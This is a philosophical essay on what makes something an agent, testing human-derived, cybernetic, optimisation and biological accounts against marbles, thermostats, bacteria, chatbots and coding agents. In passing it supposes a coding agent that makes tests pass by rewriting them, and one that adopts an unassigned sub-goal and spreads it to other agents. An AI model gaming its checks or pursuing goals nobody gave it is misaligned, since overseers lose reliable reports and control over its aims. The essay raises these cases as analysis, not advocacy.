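The first premise treats human agency as made of parts. Wittgenstein asked what remains of raising one's arm once we take away the arm's going up, and the New World Encyclopedia's *Action (philosophy)* introduces the subject with this question. On the standard theory, a mental cause remains. Douglas Lavin rejects this approach in *Über das Problem des Handelns* (2013), calling it "decompositional" because it builds an action out of something inward and something outward with a causal relation between them. He objects that this makes the agent's own understanding of what she is doing a separate item alongside her action, when it should be part of the action.

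A modest form of subtraction can survive this objection. It requires only that some beings meet some of the conditions and not others, and Malcolm's dog is such a being whether or not human action has parts. It doesn't have to treat a woman pumping water as a dog's movement with some understanding added. But then we can't assume that the dog's agency is also present, unchanged, in the woman's, and philosophers disagree about whether reason transforms the simpler powers.

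The argument has another gap between the second premise and the conclusion. If a spider acts without language, then acting doesn't require language, but the remaining items on the list may still not be enough, because the spider might be an agent partly because of something not on the list. The addict, the cat, the dog and the spider are all living things that have bodies to maintain and can do well or badly. The list leaves this out because it is obvious in the human case. These examples therefore support the claim that a living thing with the remaining capacities is an agent. Extending that claim to software requires a further argument that being alive makes no difference.

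### Do language models believe or want anything?

If we drop the requirement that an agent be alive and keep only beliefs and desires, a system is an agent when it has states that work as beliefs and desires and cause its behaviour in the right way. For List, a belief represents how things are, while a desire either represents a state to bring about or ranks several possible states. AlphaZero fits this quite well, because it represents the position on the board and ranks the positions it could reach. Language models are harder to judge, because nobody programmed a representation of the world or a ranking of outcomes into them.

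Hattiangadi denied in Montreal that language models have beliefs or desires. She sees them as statistical systems that reproduce patterns in text, and she argued that behaving like an agent doesn't show that a system has the capacities behind an agent's behaviour. Like most defenders of the standard theory, she takes a realist position, on which a system has a belief only if it has the right internal state with the right content. List considers a related argument, that a language model may give inconsistent answers to different users or differently worded prompts, so perhaps it has no stable view behind its answers and is only a "stochastic parrot", a phrase Emily Bender and colleagues introduced in 2021.

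List answers with an argument from Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann. Training rewards a model for predicting the next piece of text, whether or not the model believes anything. But beliefs might be useful for making those predictions. People who play board games, invest money or need to get from Prague to Toronto do better with an accurate picture of the world, and such a picture might also help a model predict text about these things. Its beliefs would then be by-products of training. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that it is "largely an empirical matter" whether language models have beliefs, and List agrees.

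Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked inside language models for representations of space and time, using data on places across the world, the United States and New York City, and on historical figures and news headlines. As List reports, they found representations that stayed stable when they reworded the prompt and that covered different kinds of things, such as cities and landmarks. They also found individual "space neurons" and "time neurons" that reliably encode coordinates. This counts against the idea that the models' words have no internal representations behind them. It doesn't yet show that the models have beliefs, because a belief must also guide what a system does. A model could in principle encode where Toronto is and never use that information when somebody asks for directions.

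An interpretationist would ascribe beliefs and goals to a system without searching for inner states. Daniel Dennett defines an intentional system as anything we can usefully and extensively predict by ascribing beliefs and goals to it. On this view, there is little reason not to ascribe them to a chatbot. Suppose a user says that her flight leaves in an hour. Assuming that the chatbot believes she is in a hurry is a more useful way to predict its advice than calculating billions of numbers.

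List treats success with Dennett's intentional stance as evidence of real agency rather than as what makes something an agent, just as his driving licence is evidence that he can drive but isn't the ability itself. This view answers the complaint that agency would otherwise depend on the observer, but it also means that the evidence can be stronger or weaker. A language model, unlike a dog, has trained on an enormous number of descriptions of how believers behave, so it would produce much of the same behaviour even if Hattiangadi were right. Its success in conversation should therefore count for less than success at a task whose solution isn't in the training text, such as finding the fault in a program that somebody wrote yesterday.

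Nearly all of this evidence concerns belief. List's test for control over one's actions is useful for desire. A mental state makes the difference to an action if the agent would not have performed the action without that state, and would still have performed it with that state in similar circumstances. The coding agent, for example, has written in its plan that it will make all the tests pass. An engineer can delete that line, or replace it with "make the program faster", and see whether the next commands change. She can also keep the line and vary the files. If the commands follow the goal through all these changes, the goal functions as a desire. If they stay the same however she edits the plan, the written goal isn't affecting them, though some other state might still function as a desire. Since researchers can run experiments like this, it is odd to decide in advance whether such a system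 has desires. A chatbot answering one prompt gives researchers far less behaviour to test, so the case for desires is weaker.

Calling the matter empirical assumes that beliefs and desires are whatever plays these roles. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, reads the standard theory as also requiring that the states get their meaning from within the system. A map represents a city only because people use it that way, and he thought the same was true of AI systems, including those that learn. But people also acquire their language and many of their aims from others, and Jeff Sebo warned the Montreal audience against holding AI to stricter standards than humans, who are themselves shaped by biology and upbringing. Gurnee and Tegmark's space neurons also emerged from training without anyone assigning them a meaning, and the researchers had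 to find out what they encoded.

### Where to stop

If desires and concepts can be removed from the conditions for agency, it isn't clear what prevents removing more until bacteria, and then thermostats, count as agents. Ordinary usage doesn't settle where to stop, since Alvarez and Hyman observe in *Agents and their actions* that everyday talk of agency extends to animals, plants and even inanimate things. Longin complains that neither of the two established definitions helps distinguish machines that are agents from those that aren't, because on his reading the narrow one excludes every AI system and the broad one includes them all.

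O'Brien proposes a stopping point between the two. She argues that a category containing both insects and adult humans would be too mixed to support many interesting generalisations, so she looks for conditions that exclude a bee. She imagines a bee that keeps trying to reach nectar it senses behind a barrier, however much evidence it gets that it can't pass. An intentional agent, she says, must be capable of more flexibility. It must be able to revise its information rationally, have desires that lose their force when they can't be satisfied, and have some independence from the desires that biology or a designer gave it.

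These conditions are reasonable, but the last is hard to apply. O'Brien explains it as a capacity to suppress a desire without inputs from the immediate surroundings determining the suppression. Yet her cat, which she thinks plausibly qualifies, gives up the pigeon because it has just seen a dog. AlphaZero more clearly fails the condition, since its programmers fixed what counts as winning and it can't set that aside. Adding chance wouldn't be enough to meet the condition. O'Brien imagines a computer that has an 80% chance of suppressing the desire its designer gave it and a 20% chance of acting on it. The designer no longer determines what the computer does, but it isn't clear that the computer controls it either. The same goes for a chatbot whose program picks each word partly at random.

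A defender of the subtractive route can reply that she doesn't need a single stopping point, because where to stop depends on the purpose. A court assigning blame has to stop early, at beings who can answer for what they do, while a zoologist can keep removing conditions until spiders count as agents. The standard theory would then describe one important kind of agency, intentional agency, and leave room for simpler ones. This is a good answer to the charge that every border is arbitrary, but it leaves open where agency of any kind ends, and therefore whether a thermostat is an agent.

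### What subtraction can't supply

Pacherie's criticism that starting from human agency makes it hard to describe simpler agency in positive terms applies here. Removing conditions until the spider qualifies tells us only that it doesn't endorse its motives, speak, or (probably) have concepts, all of which is equally true of the marble. The spider differs from the marble in that it guides its movements, and Frankfurt used "guidance" as a label for what still needed explaining.

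Buehler's *Guidance of Visual Attention* attempts a positive account of the simpler case. It draws on experimental psychology to explain what it is for an individual, and not just some part of it, to guide a process. Even if this account succeeds, it comes from studying how attention works, and removing conditions from the human case would not have produced it. So Pacherie's point holds against subtraction as a complete method, though not against using subtraction to find out which conditions are unnecessary.

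Starting from human agency may also be parochial. Some participants in Montreal suspected that philosophers' emphasis on reflective self-awareness and autonomy expresses one culture's idea of a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Japanese and Buddhist discussions of action without a self. It also cites the Chinese classic *Zhuangzi*, in which Butcher Ding stops thinking about what he is doing and reaches such harmony with his work that it takes no effort.

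Subtraction doesn't fully correct for this, even though reflection is the first condition it removes. On one reading of these texts, Butcher Ding's acting without reflection is the highest form of agency, achieved through long practice. The subtractive route places it lower, with the wanton and the cat. Removing conditions can't reveal a mistake in this ranking, nor can it add anything the original list left out, such as the harmony Ding achieves or the fact of being alive.

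Starting from human agency and removing conditions keeps the definition connected to what "agent" originally meant, which is hard to achieve any other way. At each step, a philosopher asks whether the remaining being still acts in the sense that a person acts when she gets up after a fall. Someone who starts from a simple criterion, such as correcting errors, can define it exactly and find it in many systems, but must then show that it has anything to do with that original meaning. If an engineer says that her coding agent is an agent, the philosopher can ask which of the human conditions it meets and which it lacks, and users can learn something from each answer. For instance, a system that wants nothing can't want to deceive them, though it may still mislead them.

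## Goal-directed behaviour without a mind

The oldest bottom-up definition is based on error correction and came out of weapons research. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces a short essay about purpose to this work. The essay helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Philosophers then spent decades refining its definition, largely to exclude things like the marble in the bowl.

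### Purpose as feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, consider only an object's inputs and outputs, not its internal structure. They count any change in an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy, and active behaviour is purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to something else. A torpedo that homes in on a ship behaves purposefully, but a clock doesn't, even though somebody built it for a purpose, because its hands aren't moving toward any final position.

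They admit that "one can interpret it" is vague. To make the idea precise they turn to negative feedback, in which the gap between an object's present state and its goal controls what it does next. In a simplified version, let g be the goal, x the object's position and k the strength of its response. At each step the object moves to

x + k(g − x)

which leaves an error of (1 − k) times the old one. With k = 0.5, the error halves every time. With k = 2.5, an error of 10 becomes −15 and then 22.5, so the object swings ever further past its goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a light-seeking machine that fails like this. They compare it to patients with disease of the cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouth, and suggest that the cerebellum's main job is to control such feedback.

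They then build up to richer behaviour by adding prediction. An amoeba follows whatever it is reacting to, while a cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. They suggest that humans may differ from other mammals partly in how many such predictions they can combine. This classification does not refer to beliefs or desires.

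The scheme conflicts with some of its own examples. Rosenblueth and colleagues write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but they also say that a frog strikes at a fly too fast for any signal to correct the movement, and their table includes purposeful behaviour without feedback. The energy requirement excludes the marble, whose energy comes from whoever lifted it. But they also class a bird's soaring flight as passive because the energy stays in the air, which would mean that a vulture gliding down to a carcass has no purpose.

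### Persistence and plasticity

Richard Braithwaite, Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel developed the behavioural approach further between the 1940s and the 1970s. They relied on two features of behaviour, plasticity and persistence. Bedau presents Nagel's version of these in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. A system's behaviour is plastic with respect to a goal if the system can reach the goal by different paths or from different starting points. Its behaviour is persistent if the system can, within limits, adjust to whatever threatens to keep it from the goal.

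Nagel's standard example of goal-directed behaviour is the way the body keeps blood at about 90% water, which doesn't require anyone to want anything. The kidneys remove water faster after a person drinks a lot. When she sweats, they slow down and the muscles release water into the blood.

Both features depend on what a system would do in other circumstances as well as on what it does. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, illustrates this with a cheetah chasing a gazelle. If the gazelle had jumped left, the cheetah would have turned left, and if the gazelle had run straight on, the cheetah would have too. An amoeba hunting smaller organisms shows the same pattern by very different physical means. Another single-celled organism, *Stentor roeseli*, has several ways of avoiding an irritant and switches between them in a non-random order. Braithwaite considered behaviour more plastic if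 it would reach the goal in a wider range of circumstances. Philosophers still use this idea, and Kodaj, in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, bases a definition of goal-directedness on it.

This distinguishes the sponge larva from the grain of sand, since only the larva corrects its course if someone moves it. But the marble passes both tests, and so does almost anything else that settles into an equilibrium. Nagel accepted that if all these systems counted, the concept would be useless because it would apply to nearly every process.

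### Nagel's independence condition

His solution was to require the variables governing the behaviour to be independent, meaning that, within limits, any value of one can occur with any value of the others.

In the marble's case, the relevant variables are its displacement from the bottom, x, and the force pushing it back. For a small displacement in a round bowl of radius R, a marble of mass m feels a force of about

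F = −mgx/R

where g is now the acceleration due to gravity. Once the displacement is given, so is the force. The marble can't be two centimetres to the left and feel the force that belongs to one centimetre, so it fails the condition.

A heated room is different. Roughly, its temperature T changes at the rate

−k(T − T_out) + qH

where T_out is the temperature outside, k depends on how well the walls insulate, q is the heater's output, and H is 1 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off. No law of nature connects H with T_out. If someone disconnects the thermostat, the heater can run through a heatwave or stay off in a frost. The heating follows the weather only because the thermostat links them, so on Nagel's view the thermostat's behaviour is goal-directed.

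The bacterium meets Nagel's condition for the same reason. Its tumbling varies with the sugar level only because a chain of proteins connects the two, and a mutant that lacks one of these proteins swims without responding to the sugar. Unlike the thermostat, the bacterium has a memory of a few seconds, and no person chose its goal. It may also balance several features of its surroundings, whereas a thermostat responds to one. Pollon (2019), in *Agency in the Natural World*, argues from studies of simple organisms, including a single-celled alga and a water flea, that they move towards the best overall place among several competing features. Nagel's condition does not depend on these differences, so it puts the bacterium and the thermostat in the same class.

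Bedau doubts that the condition excludes even systems much like the marble, and considers several readings of it. If a system needs only two independent variables, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band qualifies, because its length varies with the temperature and not with gravity. If it needs two independent restoring forces, a steel pendulum above a magnet qualifies. If the restoring forces must also be coordinated, the kidneys and muscles no longer qualify, because each responds only to the blood and not to the other. Requiring a complicated causal connection doesn't help either. Bedau imagines a pendulum whose rubber band stretches according to the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge, and that pendulum has no more of a goal than an ordinary one.

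Nagel's last version, from 1977, requires that the balance between disturbance and correction come from how the system is put together and not from the laws of nature alone. His example is the governor of a steam engine, whose spinning arms control the supply of steam. If someone disconnects the governor from the engine, the arms can stand at any angle at any engine speed. Bedau replies that the balance also depends on structure in the case of a marble in a bowl, because nothing pushes the marble back if someone shatters the bowl.

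Nagel could answer that disconnecting the thermostat differs from breaking the bowl. The disconnected heater can still be on or off in any weather, whereas the broken bowl leaves no restoring force that could vary. But in a steeper bowl, the same displacement would produce a different force. The displacement therefore fixes the force only if we take the bowl's shape for granted, just as the room's temperature fixes the heating only if we take the wiring for granted. The thermostat does differ from the bowl in having a separate part that detects the temperature and controls a separate source of energy. But this is a difference in mechanism, and the definition was supposed to depend only on behaviour.

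### The cat at the mousehole

In 1959 Israel Scheffler objected to the behavioural approach with the example of a cat crouching at an empty mousehole. The cat is waiting for a mouse, but it can't be receiving signals from a mouse that isn't there, so feedback from the goal can't be directing its behaviour. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) makes the same point with a salmon swimming home to a stream that has dried up.

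The obvious reply is that the cat would pounce if a mouse came out, and would go left if the mouse ran left. Its behaviour is therefore plastic with respect to catching a mouse, even on a day when it can't succeed. Braithwaite's version allows for this, because it is based on the range of circumstances in which the behaviour would reach the goal, and that range needn't include the actual circumstances.

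This reply makes it harder to meet Scheffler's other objection, that the same behaviour can fit several goals. If somebody put down a saucer of milk, the cat might go and drink it, so its crouching might lead to milk in some circumstances even though it isn't waiting for milk. Each mouse the cat catches also reduces the number of mice in the house, so its behaviour fits that goal too.

Experiments can sometimes show which of several possible goals a behaviour is directed at. Okasha discusses Larry Wright's example of plankton that move up and down in the water every day. This keeps the light around them fairly constant, and in natural conditions it also brings a benefit that goes with the light. Wright took the benefit to be a constant supply of oxygen, though Okasha thinks it more likely that the plankton avoid predators. Researchers can vary the light with lamps. If the plankton follow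 the lamps, their behaviour is directed at the light and not at the benefit that usually comes with it. The same method works for the coding agent. If it can make the tests pass either by fixing the program or by rewriting the tests, which it does is evidence about its goal.

But an experiment can't separate outcomes that always occur together, and no finite set of experiments covers every circumstance. Okasha concludes that behaviour heavily underdetermines the goal and that it would be better to appeal to inner states. He thinks the most promising common feature of goal-directed processes is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to produce the process. The cat then has a goal because something in it represents a mouse, even if there is no mouse. This handles both objections well, but it no longer defines goals by behaviour alone. It might also exclude many biological processes,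 since it isn't clear that anything in a tadpole represents a frog.

Human behaviour gives another reason to look inside. Okasha points out that people often pursue a goal briefly and then drop it, or change goals when an attempt fails. Someone who takes up the violin and gives up after a week did have the goal of learning it, even though she did not persist.

### Direction from a larger structure

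Daniel McShea also thinks persistence and plasticity need an explanation, but he looks outside the system. In his 2012 account, something behaves in a goal-directed way when it moves within a larger structure or field that directs it. The bacterium's sugar gradient, for example, is much bigger than the bacterium, so the gradient is still there wherever a tumble leaves it, and the bacterium can correct its course. The sound spreading out from a ship directs a torpedo that homes in on noise in the same way. This explains how behaviour can tend towards an end without a future end causing it. McShea extends the idea to people by treating a want as a larger structure within the brain that directs particular thoughts and movements.

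The gradient alone can't explain the bacterium's behaviour. A dead bacterium in the same gradient goes nowhere in particular, so the living one's receptors and motors must be part of the explanation. The thermostat fits McShea's account even less easily. The surrounding air triggers it, but the dial determines whether it heats the room to 18 degrees or 21. McShea's account also seems to count the marble as goal-directed, since the bowl surrounds the marble and directs it to the bottom from wherever it is. He treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree, so he could accept this and say that the marble has very little of it.

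### Optimising systems

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) deliberately takes this attitude to the marble. He defines an optimising system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from any configuration in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite perturbations. The condition about perturbations adds less than it seems to, because a push that leaves the system inside its basin only gives it a new starting point. The definition covers the whole physical system, so when builders put up a house, the system is the builders, the bricks and the site together. It recovers from perturbations because, if somebody removes a wall at night, the builders put it back the next day.

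Flint's simplest example is a program that calculates the square root of 2 by searching for a value of x that minimises (x² − 2)². At each step it calculates the slope, 4x(x² − 2), and subtracts a thousandth of it from its estimate. If the estimate starts at 1, the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004, and after many more steps the program reaches about 1.41421. If someone changes the estimate to 3 while the program is running, it still reaches that value, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. But if someone changes the estimate to −1, the program ends up at −1.41421, so the basin doesn't include every number the computer can store, as Flint takes it to.

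A satellite isn't an optimising system, because after a nudge it stays in its new orbit. Billiard balls rolling around a table aren't one either, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimising system, because it doesn't bring back a drop that is already outside.

The definition has to be applied to each of the six cases together with its surroundings.

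A marble and its bowl qualify as an optimising system. Flint describes a similar case, a ball in a valley, as a weak optimising system because it recovers from changes in position and speed but not from much else. If someone puts a barrier in its way, the ball stops there. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom would lift it over the barrier.

The thermostat, heater and room qualify in winter, with temperatures near the setting as the target. If someone opens a window for a while, the room later returns to those temperatures. In a heatwave the room is outside the basin, because the heater can't cool it.

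A bacterium in a dish with a sugar gradient qualifies too, though it keeps swimming and only tends to stay near the sugar. It also uses up its food. Flint suggests handling such cases by limiting the time period or assuming an outside energy source.

For the chess engine, the system includes the board and the opponent, and the target is any position in which the engine has won. The engine reaches this target from a huge range of positions against a weak player, and would probably still do so if someone removed one of its pawns, but it has no such tendency against an equally strong engine. Whether the system counts as an optimising system therefore depends on how strong the opponent is.

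The chatbot is the hardest to classify. Flint excludes a neural network that identifies faces in a single pass, because nothing in it returns to a target after a disturbance. But a chatbot has a small loop within each answer, so an engineer can test it by changing a figure halfway through a calculation. The answer has a target and a basin if the chatbot corrects the error and still gives the right total, but not if it carries on from the wrong figure. For a request such as "write me a poem", it may be hard to name any small set of targets.

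The coding agent passes much more clearly. If the engineer deletes a file the agent has written, the agent finds that the tests fail and writes the file again. It may also recover from a missing library or a misleading error message, so its basin is wide in many directions.

*Defining optimization*, a wiki page for researchers who study the foundations of agency, notes that very simple systems with an attractor satisfy most definitions of optimisation, although people are usually interested in optimisation because it is unusual or impressive. It also raises the worry that one could call any outcome the target after the fact. Flint's definition rules this out for the billiard balls, because a nudge would change their final arrangement.

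Flint classifies a tree as an optimising system but not a goal-directed agent, and a robot moving a ball to a particular place as both. He thinks retargetability may point towards agency. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change would make it pursue a different target equally well. Changing a few memory cells in the robot would do this, but no change that small would make a ball rolling on its own settle in a different part of a valley. Giving a tree leaves of a different shape would require altering the DNA in all its cells.

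Retargetability distinguishes the robot from the ball, but it measures how easily someone else can assign the system a new goal. The thermostat scores higher than the tree because it has a dial, even though nobody had to give the tree its goal. Anyone who thinks an agent must have goals of its own would rank the tree higher.

### Why the marble keeps getting in

One response is that a definition of goal-directedness can include very simple systems without being mistaken. *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) compares how different fields model a slime mould, a single-celled organism that finds the shortest route through a maze to food and, when researchers cut that route, finds the next best. Control theorists can treat it as a minimal agent because they require only a target value and negative feedback. Cognitive scientists would probably deny that it is an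 agent, because it has no working memory and doesn't represent its goal. Hallgren takes these as different modelling strategies, each useful for certain predictions. By that standard, calling a marble goal-directed when it rolls to the bottom of a bowl is pointless rather than false, because we can already fully predict where it will go from the slope of the bowl.

Thermoregulation, migration and a tadpole's growth work in quite different ways, and understanding one gives us little insight into the others. Okasha considers the possibility that we group them together only because each reminds us of a person trying to do something. That would explain why philosophers are so sure the marble doesn't belong, even though they can't find a behavioural test that excludes it. The pattern itself would still be real, since the room returns to 20 degrees whether or not anyone is watching.

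Bedau thinks the missing element is value. Suppose an animal had a marble-and-bowl organ that helped it keep its balance. The marble would roll exactly as before, but it would now be part of a goal-directed system, because its behaviour would be good for the animal. The behaviour can also benefit a user, as a steam engine's does, so assigned goals count as well.

The example shows convincingly that benefit matters to what we call a goal, but it is less clear that goal-directed behaviour requires benefit. When the last occupant moves out of a house and leaves the heating on, the thermostat no longer benefits anyone, but it goes on correcting the temperature. It would be odd to say that its behaviour stopped being goal-directed on the day of the move, even though nothing now depends on whether it succeeds. A bacterium always has something at stake because it can starve, and some biologists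 and philosophers look for the source of its goals in its need to maintain itself. The behavioural definition describes how a system steers, so the thermostat in the empty house still meets it.

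## Goals of the system's own: the biological account

A thermostat that lets a house freeze is not harmed by its failure, whereas a bacterium that fails to find food dies. The biological account of agency builds on this difference. It holds that an agent must act to keep existing, and that its goals come from that need.

Barandiaran and colleagues made the account precise in 2009. They found that earlier definitions of agency shared the idea of a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in some environment. From this they derived three conditions. The system must be distinct from its surroundings (individuality), it must be the source of what it does (interactional asymmetry), and it must act according to a norm of its own (normativity). They hold that minimal agency requires all three conditions and nothing more.

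### A system that marks itself off

A table, a lamp and a pen form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues think people treat a robot as one thing for similar reasons, because its parts hold together and the whole does a useful job. They argue that an agent must mark itself off from its surroundings. If every individual needed an observer to do this for it, that observer would need another, and so on without end. This argument shows that some individuals must exist independently of observers, but not that every agent must be one of them. A robot whose boundary depends on its engineers might still act.

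The bacterium clearly meets the condition. Its chemical reactions produce a membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue. The thermostat fails the condition because nothing it does makes or repairs its metal strip. It is hard to say which parts of the coding agent make up the system. The system might be the model, the loop that calls it, or both together with their files of notes. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) describe a similar difficulty with ChatGPT, where the system could be the text it is processing, the operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which does not depend on what it processes. None of these candidates meets the condition, because none produces itself.

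### The source of the activity

A system and its surroundings affect each other, so a definition of agency needs a criterion for which one is the source of an interaction. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow chose the one that supplies the energy, and so had to class a soaring bird as passive. Barandiaran and colleagues object that a gliding bird does act, because it steers with slight movements of its wings while the wind carries it. They also considered choosing the one whose changes precede and predict the other's. But on the way down, this test would barely distinguish a woman who dives off a cliff from one who falls, because both interact with the air in nearly the same way. The two cases differ in the instant before, when the diver's muscles take her from standing to falling.

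The solution that Barandiaran and colleagues propose is a set of three equations:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S)

S is the state of the agent and E is the state of its environment. Q is all the conditions that shape their interaction, p is the ones the agent can alter, and T is the limited time during which it alters them. The equations for S and E have the same form, so they don't make either side the source. The asymmetry comes from the equation for Δp, in which Δp depends only on the agent's state. For the diver, p includes the ground under her feet.

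The bacterium changes how often it tumbles, which affects the sugar levels it meets next. The coding agent rewrites files that it will later read. The thermostat also passes this test, at least mathematically, because the position of its strip determines whether the heater runs. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that a modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a variable or as a condition, so this test alone is unlikely to exclude the thermostat.

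The amount of energy involved doesn't exclude the thermostat either. Barandiaran points out that a whisper carrying about a billionth of a joule can set millions of people travelling to another country, whereas moving them by outside force would take at least a billion joules. A thermostat's strip also needs to move only slightly to switch on a heater of several kilowatts.

### How staying alive produces norms

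Barandiaran and colleagues use examples to show that no two of their conditions are enough for agency. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of her tremor, but trembling isn't one of her actions because no norm of hers governs it. By a norm they mean a standard that a system can fail to meet, as a bacterium can fail to find sugar but a planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity. In another example, a kitten warmed by its mother gets what its body needs, but the mother is the source of the warming.

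On the biological account, norms can arise without a designer. A living cell is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other process in the network and makes at least one other possible. Any of these processes would run down on its own, so the network lasts only as long as it keeps rebuilding itself. To do so, it needs certain conditions, such as food and an intact membrane. Sugar is good for the cell because it helps the cell continue, and a poison that breaks down the membrane is bad for it because it threatens to end it, whatever anyone else thinks. The cell also regulates its exchanges with its surroundings in ways that help maintain its own processes. The cell's organisation is therefore the source of both the norm and the cell's response to it.

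This explanation is open to doubt because it requires both self-maintenance and regulation, and it isn't obvious why the two together should produce a norm if neither does so alone. A candle flame maintains itself by melting the wax that feeds it, yet nobody thinks it has failed at anything when it goes out for lack of oxygen. A defender can reply that the flame regulates nothing, since it doesn't lean towards fresh air when the oxygen runs low. But the thermostat does regulate, and that doesn't give it a norm of its own.

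The best answer is probably that "norm" means something modest here. The bacterium regulates its movement and its existence depends on the result, so we can count the result as a success or a failure for the bacterium itself. The thermostat has no norm even in this sense, because a person chose the setting and a person gets cold if the thermostat doesn't keep to it. The coding agent's standards also come from outside it, through its training and the engineer's task, and failing a test doesn't damage it.

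The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this account to require metabolism, and infers that it rules out even minimal agency in artificial systems. But Barandiaran and colleagues say that life is sufficient for agency, not necessary, and that habits or patterns of brain activity could also form a network that keeps itself going. They do deny that a system is a model of agency if it only satisfies norms set from outside, for example by optimising a function that somebody else fixed. This excludes most AI systems because of how people build them, not because they are artificial.

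### Language models and anticipation

Barandiaran and Almendros applied the three conditions to large language models such as ChatGPT. They concluded that the models fail individuality, because people build and maintain them and their own activity doesn't sustain them. The models also fail normativity, because developers define the error that training reduces, and nothing is at stake for a model when it answers. They allow that a model's output has the structure of purposeful behaviour, because the model has learned from an enormous number of texts by people with purposes. But they think the model lacks the concern for success that would turn its operations into actions.

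As evidence, they point out that a language model can often find the mistakes in its answer when asked to, but doesn't notice them unprompted. This evidence is weaker for a coding agent, which runs its tests, reads the error message and goes back to fix the program without anyone asking. But their main point still holds, because somebody else set the standard that the program failed to meet.

Barandiaran and Almendros reach a mixed verdict on interactional asymmetry. A model on its own only responds to a prompt. They compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and has to leave notes for himself. Developers now give models similar aids, including external memory, planning, checks on their own output, tools and contact with other models. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that a system with these aids is less reactive, because it changes the conditions that determine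 its next step. They still deny that it is an agent, because none of the aids makes it produce itself or its own norms.

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, think the conditions in the 2009 account are too weak. They separate four properties that other authors often conflate. A system is autonomous if it regenerates the structures that sustain it, such as enzymes and membranes, while matter flows through it. It is goal-directed if its activity favours staying viable. It is an agent if it also changes how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of possible futures. It is open-ended if it can rebuild its own range of possibilities, including the norms by which it will count as viable.

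López-Díaz and Gershenson object that accounts like that of Barandiaran and colleagues equate agency with adaptive self-stabilisation. They argue that such a definition would be too permissive, because a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell all display stable or recurrent behaviour. The thermostat, at least, is not a counterexample to Barandiaran and colleagues' 2009 definition, which requires norms that arise from self-maintenance.

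The demand for anticipation does add something, but it is difficult to apply to the bacterium. The bacterium responds to a recent rise in the sugar level, which is a fairly good sign of more sugar ahead. Someone could call this a very simple form of anticipation, or just a reaction to the past that happens to be useful. The coding agent's plans look much more like anticipation, but the agent doesn't regenerate the structures it runs on. López-Díaz and Gershenson want to settle such cases by experiment, using a profile of measurable signs instead of a single verdict. They also say that an internal purpose alone is not enough to separate every organism from every possible machine.

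### The argument from assigned goals

The biological account supports a short argument against calling any current AI system an agent:

1. An agent must have goals of its own.
2. A goal is a system's own only if the system's continued existence depends on pursuing it.
3. No present AI system's continued existence depends on pursuing its goals.
4. So no present AI system is an agent.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. The weakest premise is the one that ties a system's ownership of a goal to its continued existence, because many organisms pursue goals that kill them. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually tears out its own sting and dies. Some strains of *E. coli* shut themselves down when a virus infects them, before the virus can multiply, which protects the bacteria around them. A Pacific salmon stops eating when it enters fresh water,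 swims upstream to spawn and then dies. It would be strange to say that spawning isn't the salmon's own goal, even though it doesn't keep the salmon alive.

For the bee, a defender can reply that the self-maintaining system is the colony, which the sting protects, and that the bee is something like a white blood cell. That view is possible, but it doesn't cover the salmon, which has no colony. A better reply is to weaken the premise. A goal might be a system's own if the system is the sort of thing that has to maintain itself, even when that goal doesn't help it do so. The salmon qualifies, since it had to feed and avoid predators for years to reach the river. But then something other than survival has to explain why spawning is one of its goals. The natural explanation is that salmon exist today because their ancestors spawned, which is a fact about the history of the species rather than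 about what keeps an individual salmon alive.

People also have many goals that their survival doesn't depend on, such as finishing a crossword. Barandiaran and Almendros answer that a person maintains more than a body. A philosopher's wish to write a good paper belongs to a network of habits, interests and plans that makes her the philosopher she is, and writing helps maintain that network. If she stopped writing, her body would survive but this identity might not. This answer explains career goals better than it explains wanting to finish a crossword, and it stretches the idea of continued existence a good deal.

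People get some of their goals from evolution and others from parents and teachers. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that norms can come from outside. They care whether the individual takes a norm on, succeeds or fails by it, and is affected by the result. So the fact that a developer gave a system its goal doesn't by itself show that the goal isn't the system's own.

AI systems can also have goals that don't come directly from people. Suppose that a coding agent adopts a sub-goal that nobody gave it and sends it to several other agents, which then pursue it too. No designer or user assigned the goal to any of them. On the biological account it isn't their own goal either, because they don't need to pursue it to keep going. Dividing goals into a system's own and those assigned to it therefore leaves out goals that a system merely picks up.

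Even if a network of habits can count as something that maintains itself, there are two reasons to doubt that a coding agent's plan does. The agent writes, follows, revises and rereads the plan, and each step depends on the others, but the file doesn't decay if the loop stops. The run also normally ends when the tests pass, so success ends the agent's activity, whereas finding sugar allows a bacterium to carry on.

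### Could an AI system's existence depend on its goals?

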